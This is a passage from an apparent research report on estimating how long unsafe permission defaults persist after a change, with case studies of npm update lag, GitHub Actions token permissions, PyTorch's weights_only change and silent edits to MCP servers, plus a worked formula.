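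1 − *s*(ask) − *s*(allow) = 0.27

The two replacement rates therefore add up to 0.73. If 20% of people would replace "ask", about 53% would replace "allow". If defaults had no effect, the rates would add up to 1, because each person would end up with the same option under either default.

The effects varied widely around the average. Defaults had a clear positive effect in 46 of the 58 comparisons and no clear effect in ten, and in the other two they made people less likely to choose the default option. They had larger effects on consumer decisions than on environmental ones. They also worked better when people saw the default as a recommendation or as the status quo. People could easily take a permission setting chosen by a well-known AI company as a recommendation.

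Researchers also disagree about whether studies of this kind can be trusted, because striking results are more likely to be published, which can inflate an average. The argument began with a larger analysis of "nudges", which include defaults, reminders, simpler forms and other ways of steering a choice. That analysis combined 447 effects and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations, according to Data Colada, a blog about research methods. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and found no evidence of an average effect after correcting for this bias. Their corrected average was 0.04, and another team's was −0.01, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026).

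Data Colada objected that averaging such different interventions means little, with or without a correction. In the Bayesian Spectacles *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues agreed that the variation was an important issue. Their original letter, as quoted by PsyPost, had already said that "some nudges might be effective" even if nudges were not effective on average.

The corrected averages cover nudges in general, so they don't show that defaults have no effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked their data for publication bias and found no sign that it had inflated the result. One method gave a higher estimate of the true average, 0.80, but they warned that another of their tests can mislead when results vary as much as these did. It seems safe to say that defaults often matter a good deal, but not to treat 27 points as a constant in a calculation.

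Permission defaults also differ from most of the choices in this literature, which people typically make once. A default that requires approval for every command interrupts the user all day, and each prompt may offer a way to stop the interruptions, whereas a default that allows everything gives no reminder that it can be changed. Yan's participants mostly preferred "ask" when they had to choose, but users of a permissive product may never face that choice. People therefore probably replace strict defaults more often than permissive ones, so a rate measured for one kind should not be used for the other.

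## Measuring how long an old default lasts after it is changed

After an author changes a default, many deployments keep using the old one. Some haven't installed the release that contains the change. Others have installed it, but a saved setting still supplies the old value. Researchers need to measure these two delays separately, because faster updates would help only the first group.

*U(t)* describes the first delay and *g* the second. Among deployments that inherited the original default, the share that still have it at time *t* is

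(1 − *U(t)*) + *U(t)* × *g*

Suppose that 70% of installations have the new release after 90 days, and that a settings file preserves the old value in a fifth of those. The old default survives in the 30% that haven't updated and in another 14% that have, for a total of 44%. If 90% had updated, the total would be 28%. Even if every installation had updated, 20% would keep the old default until people changed their stored settings.

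### How to measure each delay

A vendor can measure *U(t)* directly if running copies of its program report their version number. Outsiders can sample public projects and record when each project's lockfile moves to the new release. Either way, the sample has to include deployments that never update. If only 40 of 100 deployments ever update, half of them within ten days, the median update time among those 40 is ten days, but *U(t)* never rises above 40%.

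The estimate also has to account for deployments that shut down before updating. The Kaplan–Meier method does this by counting each deployment only while it is running. Suppose 100 copies have the old release and 20 of them update in the first week. Ten of the remaining 80 then shut down, and 14 of the 70 still running update in the second week. One-fifth of the running copies with the old release updated each week, so the estimated share that hasn't updated is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, and *U* is 36% after two weeks. Treating the ten closed copies as still running the old release would give 34%. The gap grows when many deployments are short-lived, as MCP servers on the internet seem to be.

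To measure *g*, a researcher takes deployments that have the new release, checks which value applies in each, and traces where it came from. If the replacement rate, *s*, already includes people who saved their own choice before the change, *g* should leave them out. *g* then covers only people who kept the old default because something stored it, such as an installer that wrote it into a settings file. Someone who gets the new default and switches back has made a new decision, which counts toward the replacement rate for the new default. The settings file may look identical in all three cases, so the date of the line in the project's edit history is often the best clue.

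### Vulnerable dependencies in npm over time

The npm study by Robinson and colleagues describes what packages contained on a single day, so it can't show how long an old version stays in use. *Demystifying the Vulnerability Propagation and Its Evolution via Dependency Trees* reconstructs what npm would have installed on past dates, using a database of 10.9 million package versions and a program that imitates npm's rules for choosing among them. For each date, the program ignores every version released later.

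In the earlier example of application A, toolkit B and library C, suppose C 0.0.2 came out on 1 March. The reconstructed tree for A contains C 0.0.1 on 28 February and, if B's version range allows it, C 0.0.2 on 2 March. Comparing trees from successive dates shows when a change reached new installations of A. The researchers tested the program against real installations, and 90.58% of its trees matched exactly, excluding cases it couldn't calculate.

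They then followed 53,541 versions of popular or heavily connected packages from release onward, which required nearly 11 million dependency trees. A known vulnerability entered one of these packages' trees in 243,448 cases. It later left in 60% of those cases, after 371 days on average, and was still there at the end of the follow-up period in the other 40%.

The paper's introduction says that 90% of vulnerable dependencies can be removed over time, but the detailed results don't include that figure. In those results, 84% of the paths from a package to a vulnerable dependency disappeared. A package may have several such paths, and the vulnerability stays until the last one is gone, which helps explain why only 60% of cases ended in removal. The 60% figure is the better guide for a default in a shared library.

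The 371-day average is a poor estimate of update lag. It counts from when the vulnerable version enters the dependency tree, often long before anyone has found the flaw or released a fix, so it includes time when there was nothing to update to. It also excludes the 40% of cases in which the vulnerability never left the tree. And the trees show only what npm would install afresh on each date, so they miss copies already running, which may go unchanged for years.

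About 88% of the removals happened before the vulnerability became public, so most of these packages didn't need a security advisory to get a safer version. They received new releases through the version ranges their authors had declared. A corrected permission default could spread in the same way, which is encouraging because permission defaults seldom get an advisory.

### How ranges, pins and maintainers add up to a delay

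In the same study, 53% of the surviving paths had at least one dependency fixed to an exact version, compared with 26% of the paths that disappeared. In 62% of the surviving paths, the newest version that the declared range allowed was itself vulnerable, compared with 16% of the others. In some of these cases nobody had released a fix, while in others a fix may have existed outside the allowed range.

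Everyone between the maintainer who changes a default and its user can delay the change. Suppose A depends on B, B depends on C, and C's maintainer tightens a default in version 1.1.0 on 1 January. If B accepts any later 1.x release, a new installation of A gets the change the same day. If B pins version 1.0.4, the change can't reach A until B's maintainer publishes an update, perhaps on 1 March. If A also pins B, A's maintainer has to publish another update, perhaps on 1 April. A company that runs A from a lockfile and refreshes it twice a year might install that update on 1 July. The change has then taken six months to arrive, though no single step took more than three. If B's maintainer has abandoned the project, the change may never arrive unless A's maintainer overrides B's pin or replaces B.

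How long an old default lasts also depends on the version number of the release that changes it. By convention, a change that breaks existing programs belongs in a major release, and stricter defaults tend to break programs that relied on the looser ones. But a dependency range such as `^1.0.4` excludes version 2.0.0, so an author who follows the convention may prevent most existing users from getting the safer default automatically. Putting the change in a minor release will reach those users sooner but break some of their programs.

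### Update lag in AI projects

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the code repositories of 52 open-source language models. Half of the package updates it studied came within 11 days of the release of a version without the vulnerability, far sooner than the year in npm. That figure counts only updates that somebody made, so it should not be taken as the typical lag across all the repositories. Only nine repositories (17.3%) had accepted any code change related to a vulnerability. Among the repositories with a file declaring their dependencies, 75.8% listed at least one vulnerable version.

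These are also model repositories, many of them research code from several years ago, and agents may behave differently. For skills, the best figure comes from the ClawHub study by Li and colleagues, which found that skill developers had upgraded or removed the vulnerable dependency in only 1.7% of cases after six months. Host applications that update themselves should do far better. Older options can still persist among MCP servers. In August 2026, 308 of the servers Kraishan scanned declared SSE, a connection method that MCP has deprecated.

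The most useful measurement for a current agent would be the weekly share of active copies on each version after a release that changed a default. Download counts for each version would make adoption look faster than it is, because a machine that stays on the old release adds no downloads. Better data would come from asking a random sample of users to run the program's version command, or from the vendor publishing the weekly shares.

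### The GitHub Actions token

The clearest case of a stored setting outlasting a changed default is in GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated tasks for software projects. A workflow file describes one or more jobs, such as testing new code, and each job consists of steps. Many steps use actions, add-ons that anyone can write. While a job runs, GitHub gives it a temporary credential, `GITHUB_TOKEN`, that lets its steps read or change the repository. Like an agent's plugin, an action works with permissions that someone else set beforehand.

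A workflow file can state what the token may do. If it doesn't, a setting stored with the repository decides. That setting originally allowed writing to nearly everything, including the code. In February 2023, GitHub changed the default to read-only because the old one was "too permissive", but announced that no existing enterprise, organisation or repository would be affected. What happened to new ones depended on where someone created them:

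| Created after the change | Initial token setting |
| :- | :- |
| Enterprise | Read-only |
| Organisation within an enterprise | Copied from the enterprise |
| Organisation outside an enterprise | Read-only |
| Repository within an organisation | Copied from the organisation |
| Repository on a personal account | Read-only |

Repositories created after GitHub changed the default can still inherit the old one. If a company set up its organisation in 2020 and never changed the setting, a repository it creates there today still starts with a token that has write access. A researcher who sorted repositories by creation date would put this one in the wrong group.

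GitHub runs the service, so users had no release to install, and *U(t)* was effectively 100% on the first day. The old default persisted only because of *g*. For existing repositories with the old setting, *g* also started at 100%, because GitHub chose not to change them, and it could fall only as owners changed the setting themselves.

Six months later, few seem to have done so. In August 2023 the security company Palo Alto Networks published an analysis of the 2,000 most-starred public projects that used GitHub Actions. The company read the token's permissions from GitHub's run logs and compared them with what the actions in each workflow needed. In 80% of the projects, the workflow files didn't specify permissions, so the stored setting applied. Of those projects, 86% gave the token more permissions than it needed.

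That 86% is the closest available figure for *g*, but it measures something slightly different. A project with the old setting would not count as too permissive if its workflows needed write access, while a project with the new read-only setting might count if its actions needed no access, as was true of about half of the 1,000 popular actions the company analysed. The most-starred projects may also have more careful owners than most. Still, the figure makes it unlikely that many owners had switched to read-only on their own.

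GitHub later acknowledged that default settings still gave "a significant number of workflows" a token with full write access that they didn't need. It explained that owners might hesitate to switch an old repository to read-only because doing so can break workflows that have run for years, and because it is hard to tell in advance which permissions each step of a complicated workflow needs. GitHub released a tool that monitors a workflow run and recommends the smallest set of permissions. An owner who follows the security advice may spend an afternoon repairing a project that would have kept working if they had left the setting alone.

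Studies of workflow files alone can't measure *g*, because the files don't contain the stored setting. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (Abrokwah and Ghaleb, 2025) found no permissions block in 71.2% of 382 workflows from active Java, Python and C++ projects. It describes the token as having write access by default and doesn't mention the 2023 change. Some of those repositories presumably had the read-only setting, so 71.2% is an upper limit on the share of workflows that still inherited the old default.

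GitHub does not always exempt existing users. GitHub's *Immutable subject claims for GitHub Actions OIDC tokens* (2026) announced a safer way for workflows to identify themselves to cloud providers, which applies automatically to repositories created after 18 June 2026. But GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) describes a restriction on which workflows can write to a shared file cache, and mentions no exemption for older repositories, although the change makes caching worse for some of them. A vendor's past behaviour is therefore a poor guide to *g*, and researchers have to check each announcement for what happens to existing users.

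### Why 99.8% and 46.3% can't be compared

Two well-known figures can't show whether the new default halved excess privilege on GitHub, because one counts workflows and the other counts jobs. Before the change, one study found that 99.8% of workflows had more privilege than they should. In October 2026, *Granite*, by Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, found excess privilege in 46.3% of 12,915 jobs.

The earlier study covered about 447,000 workflows from 213,000 repositories, collected up to July 2021. Its 99.8% figure is the share of workflows that had no permissions field and so ran with whatever the default allowed. Only 900, or 0.2%, had the field. GitHub had only introduced it in 2021, so few developers would have had time to use it.

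Moazen and colleagues took 500 workflows from the most-starred repositories and used a public database to look up which permissions each action needed. They counted a job as overprivileged if at least one step received a permission that only another step needed. In their example, one step lists the files changed in a proposed contribution, which requires only read access. A later step posts comments on the contribution, which requires write access. GitHub grants permissions to a whole job, so the first step gets write access too.

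The developer in that example followed GitHub's recommendation and listed exactly the permissions the job requires. The job still counts as overprivileged, whether the repository's default was read-only or write. The 46.3% therefore measures how often steps with different needs share a job, and is almost no evidence of how many repositories kept the old default.

The share of overprivileged jobs depends heavily on the denominator. It is 46.3% of all 12,915 jobs, but that total includes single-step jobs, which can't be overprivileged under this definition, and jobs whose needs the database didn't cover. Among the 6,175 jobs that had several steps with known needs, 5,986 (97%) were overprivileged.

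The share with no permissions set in the workflow file is a more consistent series. It was 99.8% of workflows in 2021, 80% of popular projects in 2023, and 71.2% of the 382 workflows studied by Abrokwah and Ghaleb. This suggests more developers now set the token's permissions themselves, which would raise *s*. But the later samples contain more popular or active projects, whose developers may always have been more careful, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

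A fair test of the new default would compare repositories created on personal accounts in January 2023 with similar ones created in March, and read the token's permissions from their logs. It would have to exclude new repositories in organisations, because they inherit the organisation's setting. Checking the January group again each year would show how quickly *g* falls when nobody forces the change.

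### PyTorch 2.6 and the people who switched it back

PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models, handled a similar change in almost the opposite way. Its `torch.load` function reads a saved model from a file. Many of these files use pickle, a Python format that can run code while it loads, so opening a stranger's model could run any code they had put in it. PyTorch had a safer option, `weights_only=True`, which allows only a short list of approved operations, but developers had to turn it on.

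PyTorch 2.6, released on 29 January 2025 according to the newsletter Weekly Project News, made the safer option the default. The developer mikaylagawarecki announced the change in *BC-Breaking Change* and noted that PyTorch had warned about it since version 2.4. PyTorch described the change as an important security improvement that would break compatibility with some existing code. Even old programs that called `torch.load` without choosing a value got the safer behaviour as soon as their owners installed 2.6.

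For those programs, *g* is close to zero and most of the delay is in *U(t)*, which can still be long. In May 2025, nearly four months after the release, one developer asked how to bring a 2.6 security fix to version 2.1.2.

Some people also had a reason to restore the old behaviour, because certain models stopped loading. *PickleBall* (2025), which describes a tool for loading such models safely, also reports how many popular models the new default would reject. Its sample came from repositories on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, that offered only pickle files. Of the 1,426 repositories that could be analysed, 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that the new default couldn't load. People downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in one month.

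The researchers say that user pressure has led library maintainers to switch the protection off. For example, the loading function in flair, a text-analysis library, turns the safer option off because flair's models need operations outside PyTorch's approved list. One flair model has more than a million downloads. Its users may have the latest PyTorch and still load the file the old way because of a line of code they didn't write.

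In March 2025, seven weeks after the release of PyTorch 2.6, gimdonghui (2025), in *Fix*, added `weights_only=False` to a copy of a speech library, citing compatibility with the new version. In 2026 Ultralytics, which makes object-detection software, introduced safe loading as an option that users have to turn on. An earlier version of its loading function had set `weights_only=False` whenever the caller gave no value, to avoid PyTorch's warnings. A warning meant to prepare developers for a safer default can thus lead them to write the unsafe value into their code, where it will remain after the default changes.

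People can also keep the old default without editing any code. PyTorch's *Miscellaneous Environment Variables* (2025) lists a setting that restores it across a machine, for every program that doesn't set its own value. Someone might turn this on to get one old model working and forget about it, and it would stay on through later updates. Another setting forces safe loading even where the code specifies unsafe loading.

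None of this shows how often users switched back to the old default. The 15.4% is the share of repositories that give users a reason to switch back, but most of those users may instead have approved the few extra operations they needed or avoided the model. To estimate the rate, a researcher could count the public projects that added `weights_only=False` after the announcement and divide by the number that had previously relied on PyTorch's default. The researcher would also need to weight each library by its number of users, since one line in flair affects far more people than one line in a private script.

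GitHub avoided breaking existing projects, but the old permission stayed in place until each owner acted. PyTorch's change broke some projects, and the old permission returned mainly where somebody had a reason to restore it. PyTorch's approach looks better for shortening the life of an unsafe default, provided that people who need an exception can make a narrow one. Otherwise they may turn off the whole protection, as flair did.

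### Changes that arrive too easily

The problem with some software is that changes take effect immediately. A remote MCP server, for example, runs on its operator's computers, so all users get a new version at the same time, without installing anything and possibly without noticing.

Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers in the official MCP registry that had more than one. The description, packages or network address had changed for just over half of them. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination behind them changed.

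Most of these changes were probably harmless. By far the most common was an edited description, found in 36.4% of the servers, and even a corrected spelling mistake would count. But descriptions matter in MCP because a model may rely on them to select what to use. More seriously, 370 servers (4.2%) kept their registry name but moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan believes most of these moves were routine, but points out that neither the registry nor the user's program can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

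Servers that changed also did so quickly. At least half of them first changed on the day they appeared, for a median of zero days. A few servers published new versions constantly, including one with 1,159, but limiting how much each server could contribute barely altered the share that had moved to another host.

The registry's records probably understate how much changes, because they don't include tool definitions (each tool's description and required input). An operator could add a delete function to a tool that previously only read files, and the registry wouldn't record it.

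A saved approval can remain in force after the tool it covers has changed. Suppose a user tells an agent not to ask again about a tool called `manage_files`, which at the time only lists files. If the host application saves the approval under that name, and the operator later lets the tool delete files, the agent may delete them without a prompt. A measurement of *g* would miss this change because the permission setting stayed the same, so for plugins it is worth recording what the approved tool could do as well as whether the approval is still there.

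### Automatic updates or pinning

An unsafe default lasts longer when projects pin versions than when they update automatically, but automatic updates also deliver mistakes and attacks. In March 2025, an attacker took over `tj-actions/changed-files`, a popular GitHub action, and added code that copied passwords and keys into the logs of the projects using it. According to Moazen and colleagues, the attack affected an estimated 23,000 repositories.

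Many of those projects would have seemed to use a fixed version. Developers usually refer to an action by a tag, such as `v47`, but the action's owner can move a tag to different code. The attacker moved many existing tags to the malicious code, so a project that had named the same version for a year could still receive it. Only a commit hash, a long code calculated from the contents, identifies one exact copy. Abrokwah and Ghaleb found at least one action pinned this way in only 6.3% of workflows, while 93.7% used tags. GitHub now lets organisations require commit hashes.

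A hash would have kept out the malicious code, but it also keeps out every later correction until someone replaces the hash. As a compromise, the npm researchers recommend locking versions and updating them on a schedule. If a team installs each new release 14 days after it appears, it gets safer defaults two weeks late but avoids any malicious release discovered in that time. That seems a good trade for most teams, since two weeks add little to the life of a default that may already be years old. However, it works only if someone keeps to the schedule and makes an exception for urgent fixes.

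With permissions, unlike vulnerabilities, a team can pin the code and also state the setting it wants, for example by adding a read-only permissions block to a GitHub workflow or choosing an agent's starting mode. That setting then survives late updates and loosened defaults, but it also stays the same when the default improves. This does little harm if the setting is strict. If it is permissive, the team has recreated the problem of GitHub's old repositories, so it makes sense to set restrictions explicitly and give permissive exceptions an end date.

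Users can't pin the code of a remote MCP server because the operator controls it. Kraishan suggests that the host application record the server's address when the user first connects, report any later change, and require the user's consent again if the server moves to another host. The application could treat tool definitions the same way, although an operator could still change what a tool does without changing its definition.

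Asking users for permission again after every edit would probably backfire, since Anthropic's users already approve most of the prompts they see. If they were prompted about corrected spelling, they would get used to clicking through and miss the prompt that mattered. A host application would do better to ask only when there is a new address, a new tool, or an existing tool that has gained the ability to make changes.

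## Combining the measurements into an estimate

Suppose an SDK runs tools without asking, and its maintainers release a version that asks first. Three months later, they want to know how many deployments still run tools without asking because of the old default. They can estimate this by combining the quantities from the previous sections in one formula, but a single uncertain input can change the estimate severalfold.

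### The formula

Among deployments that existed when the default changed, the number still governed by the old value at time *t* is

*N* × *q* × [1 − *U(t)* × (1 − *g*)]

*N* × *q* is the number of deployments that inherited the old default. *U(t)* × (1 − *g*) is the share of those deployments that have installed the new release and kept no stored copy of the old value. The old default survives in the remaining share, 1 − *U(t)* × (1 − *g*).

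*U(t)* and *g* should describe deployments that inherited the default, because people who replaced it may update on a different schedule. *N* should exclude deployments that have shut down by time *t*, which matters most for short-lived software such as public MCP servers.

New deployments can also start with the old value, because someone installs an old release or copies an old template. If *M* is the number of deployments that started after the change and are still running, and *v* is the share of them that still use an old release or template, they add

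*M* × *v* × *q*

Developers and users can also replace the old value in a new deployment, so the inherited share appears again. Their replacement rates may have changed since, but one value of *q* is good enough for a first estimate.

Unless *N* and *M* already exclude agents that can't use the permission, the estimate needs one more factor. If *h* is the share of deployments with the old default whose agent has the necessary tool and any credential it needs, the full estimate is

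*h* × *q* × {*N* × [1 − *U(t)* × (1 − *g*)] + *M* × *v*}

### A worked example

The simplest version leaves out new deployments and assumes every agent can use the permission. Only one of its five inputs is measured.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Deployments when the default changed (*N*) | 1,000,000 | Assumed |
| Developers who replace the default | 37.2% | Share of applications with an approval gate, from Majeed and colleagues |
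| Deployers who replace it | 20% | Assumed |
| Deployments updated after three months (*U*) | 0.5 | Assumed |
| Updated deployments that keep the old value (*g*) | 0.6 | Assumed |

Developers leave the default alone in 62.8% of cases, and deployers leave it alone in 80% of those, so 50.24% of deployments (0.628 × 0.8), or 502,400, inherit it. Half of these, 251,200, haven't updated. Of the half that have, 60% (150,720) keep the old value in a stored setting. The old default therefore still applies to 401,920 deployments (251,200 + 150,720).

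*AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, from The Decoder, reports that new Claude Code users fully auto-approve 20% of sessions. The 20% assumed here matches that figure only by coincidence. Those users were loosening a strict default, while the deployers in this example would be tightening a permissive one.

Suppose 200,000 deployments have started since the change and 30% of them use an old release or template. They add 200,000 × 0.3 × 0.5024, or 30,144, for a total of 432,064. If 70% of the agents in that total have a tool that the permission covers, the final estimate is about 302,000. The 200,000, 30% and 70% figures are also assumptions.

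Coding agents now choose many of the packages in new projects, so their choices give some evidence on *v*. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave two coding agents 60 programming tasks, ten for each of six package ecosystems, and ran each task three times. The tasks never mentioned a package. In runs where the agent declared the expected package, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 chose an out-of-date version 29% of the time, and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so 39% of the time.

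The rates behind those averages differ widely between ecosystems. Both agents chose an old version in every GitHub Actions run, typically by writing a version tag from memory, such as `v4` of an action whose latest release was 7.0.1. They never chose an old version in npm or PyPI, because they mostly used commands that fetch the latest release. Excluding the GitHub Actions runs lowers the averages to 10% and 22%.

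The new deployments in the example would add between zero (if *v* were 0%) and 100,480 (if *v* were 100%) before the adjustment for tools. Even the right ecosystem's figure would be only a rough guide, because an out-of-date release may still contain the new default, and people also start projects without a coding agent.

Direct evidence on *h* is harder to find. Stein's 65% figure for tools that make changes, cited by Majeed and colleagues, is a share of tool use. The share of agents with at least one such tool could be much higher, because an agent often has several tools. If every agent had five tools, and each tool independently had a 65% chance of being one that makes changes, 99% of agents would have at least one. For a narrower permission, such as deleting database records, *h* could be tiny. *h* is best measured among deployments that still have the old default, since developers may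 be more likely to add gates to agents with dangerous tools.

### Which assumptions matter most

Changing one input at a time shows where better evidence would help. The table starts from the 401,920 deployments in the simple version of the example.

| Input | Range tried | Deployments with the old default |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Deployers' replacement rate | 5% to 50% | 477,280 to 251,200 |
| Developers' rate, allowing only for sampling error | 35.0% to 39.5% | about 416,000 to 387,000 |
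| Developers' rate among users of official SDKs | 23% to 46% | about 493,000 to 346,000 |
| Share of deployments held by applications with gates | 10% to 90% | 576,000 to 64,000 |
| Share updated (*U*) | 0 to 1 | 502,400 to 301,440 |
| Share of updated deployments keeping the old value (*g*) | 0 to 1 | 251,200 to 502,400 |

The largest error comes from the only measured input, the 37.2%, which is a share of applications, while the formula needs a share of deployments. Suppose the applications with gates include a few very popular ones and together account for 90% of deployments. Developers would then have replaced the default in 900,000 of the million deployments. Of the other 100,000, 80,000 would still have the default after deployers made their changes, and 64,000 after three months of updates, which is less than a sixth of the original estimate.

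A confidence interval would not reflect the difference between counting applications and counting deployments, which could change the estimate by more than 300,000 deployments. It would cover only random sampling error, which for the study's 1,714 applications is about two percentage points either way, or some 15,000 deployments.

Looking up a few applications would narrow the estimate a great deal. Suppose that three applications hold 600,000 of the million deployments and that all three have gates. If applications with gates hold between 10% and 90% of the remaining 400,000, the estimate is between about 26,000 and 230,000. That range is still wide, but it is less than half as wide as before, and the researcher has had to check only three applications.

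The last two rows of the table show why updates may achieve less than maintainers expect. If everyone in the example installed the new release, the number of deployments with the old default would fall from 401,920 to 301,440. If nobody else updated but the deployments that already had the new release dropped their stored values, it would fall further, to 251,200. If *g* were 1, updating alone would change nothing, and the number would be 502,400 whether half of the deployments had the new release or all of them did. GitHub's change to its workflow token started with *g* at 1.

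### Checking the estimate against real configurations

A researcher can test the estimate by choosing deployments at random and finding out which value applies in each. Suppose that 84 of 200 deployments still have the old default. The share, *p*, is 42%, and a simple 95% confidence interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *n* is the number of deployments in the sample. This gives 42% plus or minus 6.8 points, or about 35% to 49%. The example predicted 40%, which fits. The version in which applications with gates hold 90% of deployments predicted 6%, which doesn't, so even a modest sample can settle the largest uncertainty. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many deployments.

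An estimate can also match the sample by luck if one input is too high and another is too low. To catch this, the researcher should record each deployment's installed release, the value in force and who set it. Suppose that 104 of the 200 deployments had inherited the old default, that 52 of those had updated, and that 32 of the 52 had kept the old value. Then *q* is 52%, *U* is 50% and *g* is 62%. Those 32 and the 52 that hadn't updated make up all 84 deployments with the old value. Only 52 deployments provide evidence about *g*, so its interval is wide, from about 48% to 75%.

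The simple formula fails when the sample contains no cases, because it gives an interval of zero width. Kraishan used the Wilson interval, which avoids this problem. With no cases in a sample of *n*, its upper limit at 95% confidence is 3.84/(*n* + 3.84). Kraishan's scanner found no hidden instructions in the tool descriptions of 14,353 MCP servers, which gives an upper limit of 0.027% for the kind it could detect.

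In the nine npm runs where Claude Code declared the expected package, it never declared an old version, which puts the upper limit on the rate of old versions at 30%. Sharma and colleagues ran each task three times, so some of the nine runs are probably repeats of the same task, which makes the true uncertainty larger. Similarly, if one company's managed settings govern all 200 machines in a sample of deployments, the researcher has learned about only one decision.

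### Where to find a sample

A vendor can sample its active installations, and a company can sample from its list of machines. Outsiders mostly have to use public repositories. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) lists 40,585 actively maintained GitHub repositories and includes the coding agent configuration files found in 4,738 of them. Of these, 2,525 were set up for Claude Code, but only 415 of those contained a settings file.

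A researcher studying a Claude Code default should sample from all 2,525 repositories. Sampling only the 415 with a settings file would exaggerate how often people replace the default, because it is most likely to have survived in repositories without that file. Even then, the repositories won't show users' personal settings.

The list also leaves out many kinds of project, because Galster and colleagues required an open-source licence, at least two contributors, ten stars and 352 commits, and a minimum age of 18 months. They ran their search in March 2026, so every repository on the list is older than MCP, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The list is useful for studying how established projects configure agents, but it can't provide a sample of applications built for MCP from the start.

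Kapner and colleagues decided not to give confidence intervals for their 2,660 repositories because they hadn't drawn the sample at random and some repositories may share copied components. They were right, because a narrow interval around a convenience sample would suggest that the sample represents all deployments, which the calculation can't show.

### Errors in reading the configurations

A researcher with thousands of files will probably have a program or a model read them, and a person then needs to check some of its answers. Kraishan labelled 42 flagged findings by hand for each of seven types of security weakness. For command injection, which lets an attacker run commands through a server, only seven of the 42 were real. Multiplying the original rate of 1.06% by that share reduced it to 0.18%. Kraishan also read 120 files that the scanner had not flagged and found real problems in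 two of them. The corrected rate doesn't account for such misses, so Kraishan treats it as a lower limit.

Agreement between two programs doesn't prove that a measurement is correct. When Kapner and colleagues misjudged blanket permissions for `find`, a second program written to check their scanner made the same mistake, because both relied on the same misunderstanding of Claude Code. Kapner and colleagues also separate three claims that are easy to confuse: that a file contains a setting, that the program reading the file gives the setting a certain meaning, and that someone's agent uses it. Their study did not test the third.

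Claude Code's auto mode shows why the distinction matters for *g*. According to Anthropic, auto mode suspends saved rules broad enough to run any code, such as a rule allowing every Python program, until the user switches to another mode. The settings file stays the same, so a researcher who read only the file would conclude that the old approval was still in force. At least part of the sample is therefore worth testing with the harmless action described earlier, to see whether the agent stops.

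### Reporting a range

The example's answer of 401,920 has six digits, but its inputs justify one at most. A fair report would give an estimate of about 400,000 out of a million deployments still having the old default, if applications with gates held 37% of deployments. It would also give the range, from 64,000 if that share were 90% to 576,000 if it were 10%, along with the date and a list of which inputs were assumptions.

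Varying several inputs together widens the range. If the deployers' rate can also be anywhere from 5% to 50%, the limits become 40,000 and 684,000. Either limit requires both inputs to be at their extremes, so the limits are less likely than the values between them. If there is evidence for how likely different values are, a researcher can draw each input at random several thousand times, recalculate the estimate each time and report the middle 95% of the results. Without that evidence, this method only makes guesses look more precise, and a table of alternatives is better.

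Each percentage also needs a clear denominator. Kapner and colleagues found a settings file with broad permission to run code in 67 repositories, which were 2.5% of all agent setups but 12.6% of those with any hooks or settings. A researcher could estimate how many deployments have such a permission by multiplying the number of all setups by 2.5%, or the number with hooks or settings by 12.6%. Multiplying all setups by 12.6% would give an estimate five times too high.

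### Signs of a bad estimate

Using a download count for *N* is the easiest error to spot. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* gives several counts of the reach of one design choice in the MCP SDKs, including more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. The estimate is proportional to *N*, so using downloads instead of instances would make it 750 times as large.

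Another error is to treat the number of environments that contain a package as the amount of harm. In September 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of several popular npm packages to steal cryptocurrency. *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack* (2025), by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that 99% of cloud environments contained at least one of the packages before the attack. The malicious code reached at least 10% of environments in about two hours, but the attacker reportedly stole very little. Wiz's *Axios NPM Distribution Compromised in Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes a similar attack on axios, which is present in about 80% of environments. Wiz saw the malicious code run in 3% of the affected environments.

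Those percentages shouldn't go into an estimate for a permission default, which takes effect far more readily than malicious code available for a few hours. But the caution about harm still applies. The 302,000 deployments in the example have an agent that can act without asking. The formula doesn't estimate how many of those agents will do something their owners would have refused. That number depends on the model, the tasks and whether anyone attacks the agents.

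An estimate is also suspect if it takes its update lag from another ecosystem without justification. *How Quickly Do Development Teams Update Their Vulnerable Dependencies?* (2024) measured npm, PyPI and Cargo, the Rust package manager, separately. Half of the npm packages had a time out of date below 582 days, PyPI had the lowest average of the three, and some packages reached 4,495 days. Lags can also change over time. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) distinguishes accidental lag from a cooldown, a deliberate wait before installing a new release to protect against attacks. Dependabot, GitHub's automatic update tool, added cooldowns in 2025, so older measurements would miss any delay its users have since chosen.

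If an SDK exists in several languages, each version needs its own *U*. Suppose 600,000 deployments use the TypeScript version and 40% of them have updated, while 400,000 use the Python version and 70% have updated. The combined *U* is 52%. A researcher who had only the npm figure and applied it to both would put *U* at 40% and overstate the number of deployments still on the old release by 120,000.

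## What maintainers can change for downstream users

A maintainer who wants fewer deployments to run with an unsafe default has options ranging from adding a sentence to the manual to replacing the software on every user's machine. Stronger options reach more people but also break more programs, which gives users a reason to stay on an old version, fork the code or loosen the new setting.

| Option | Whom it reaches | What it breaks | How people get round it |
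| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Documentation | People who read it, mostly new users | Nothing | Not reading it |
| Warning | People who run a release that prints it | Very little | Ignoring or silencing it |
| Deprecation | People who install the old release again | Nothing by itself | Keeping the old release |
| Safer default | People who update and have no stored value | Programs that relied on the old behaviour | Loosening the setting, or not updating |
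| Enforced limit | People who update, whatever their settings | Legitimate uses that have no exception | Forks and old releases |
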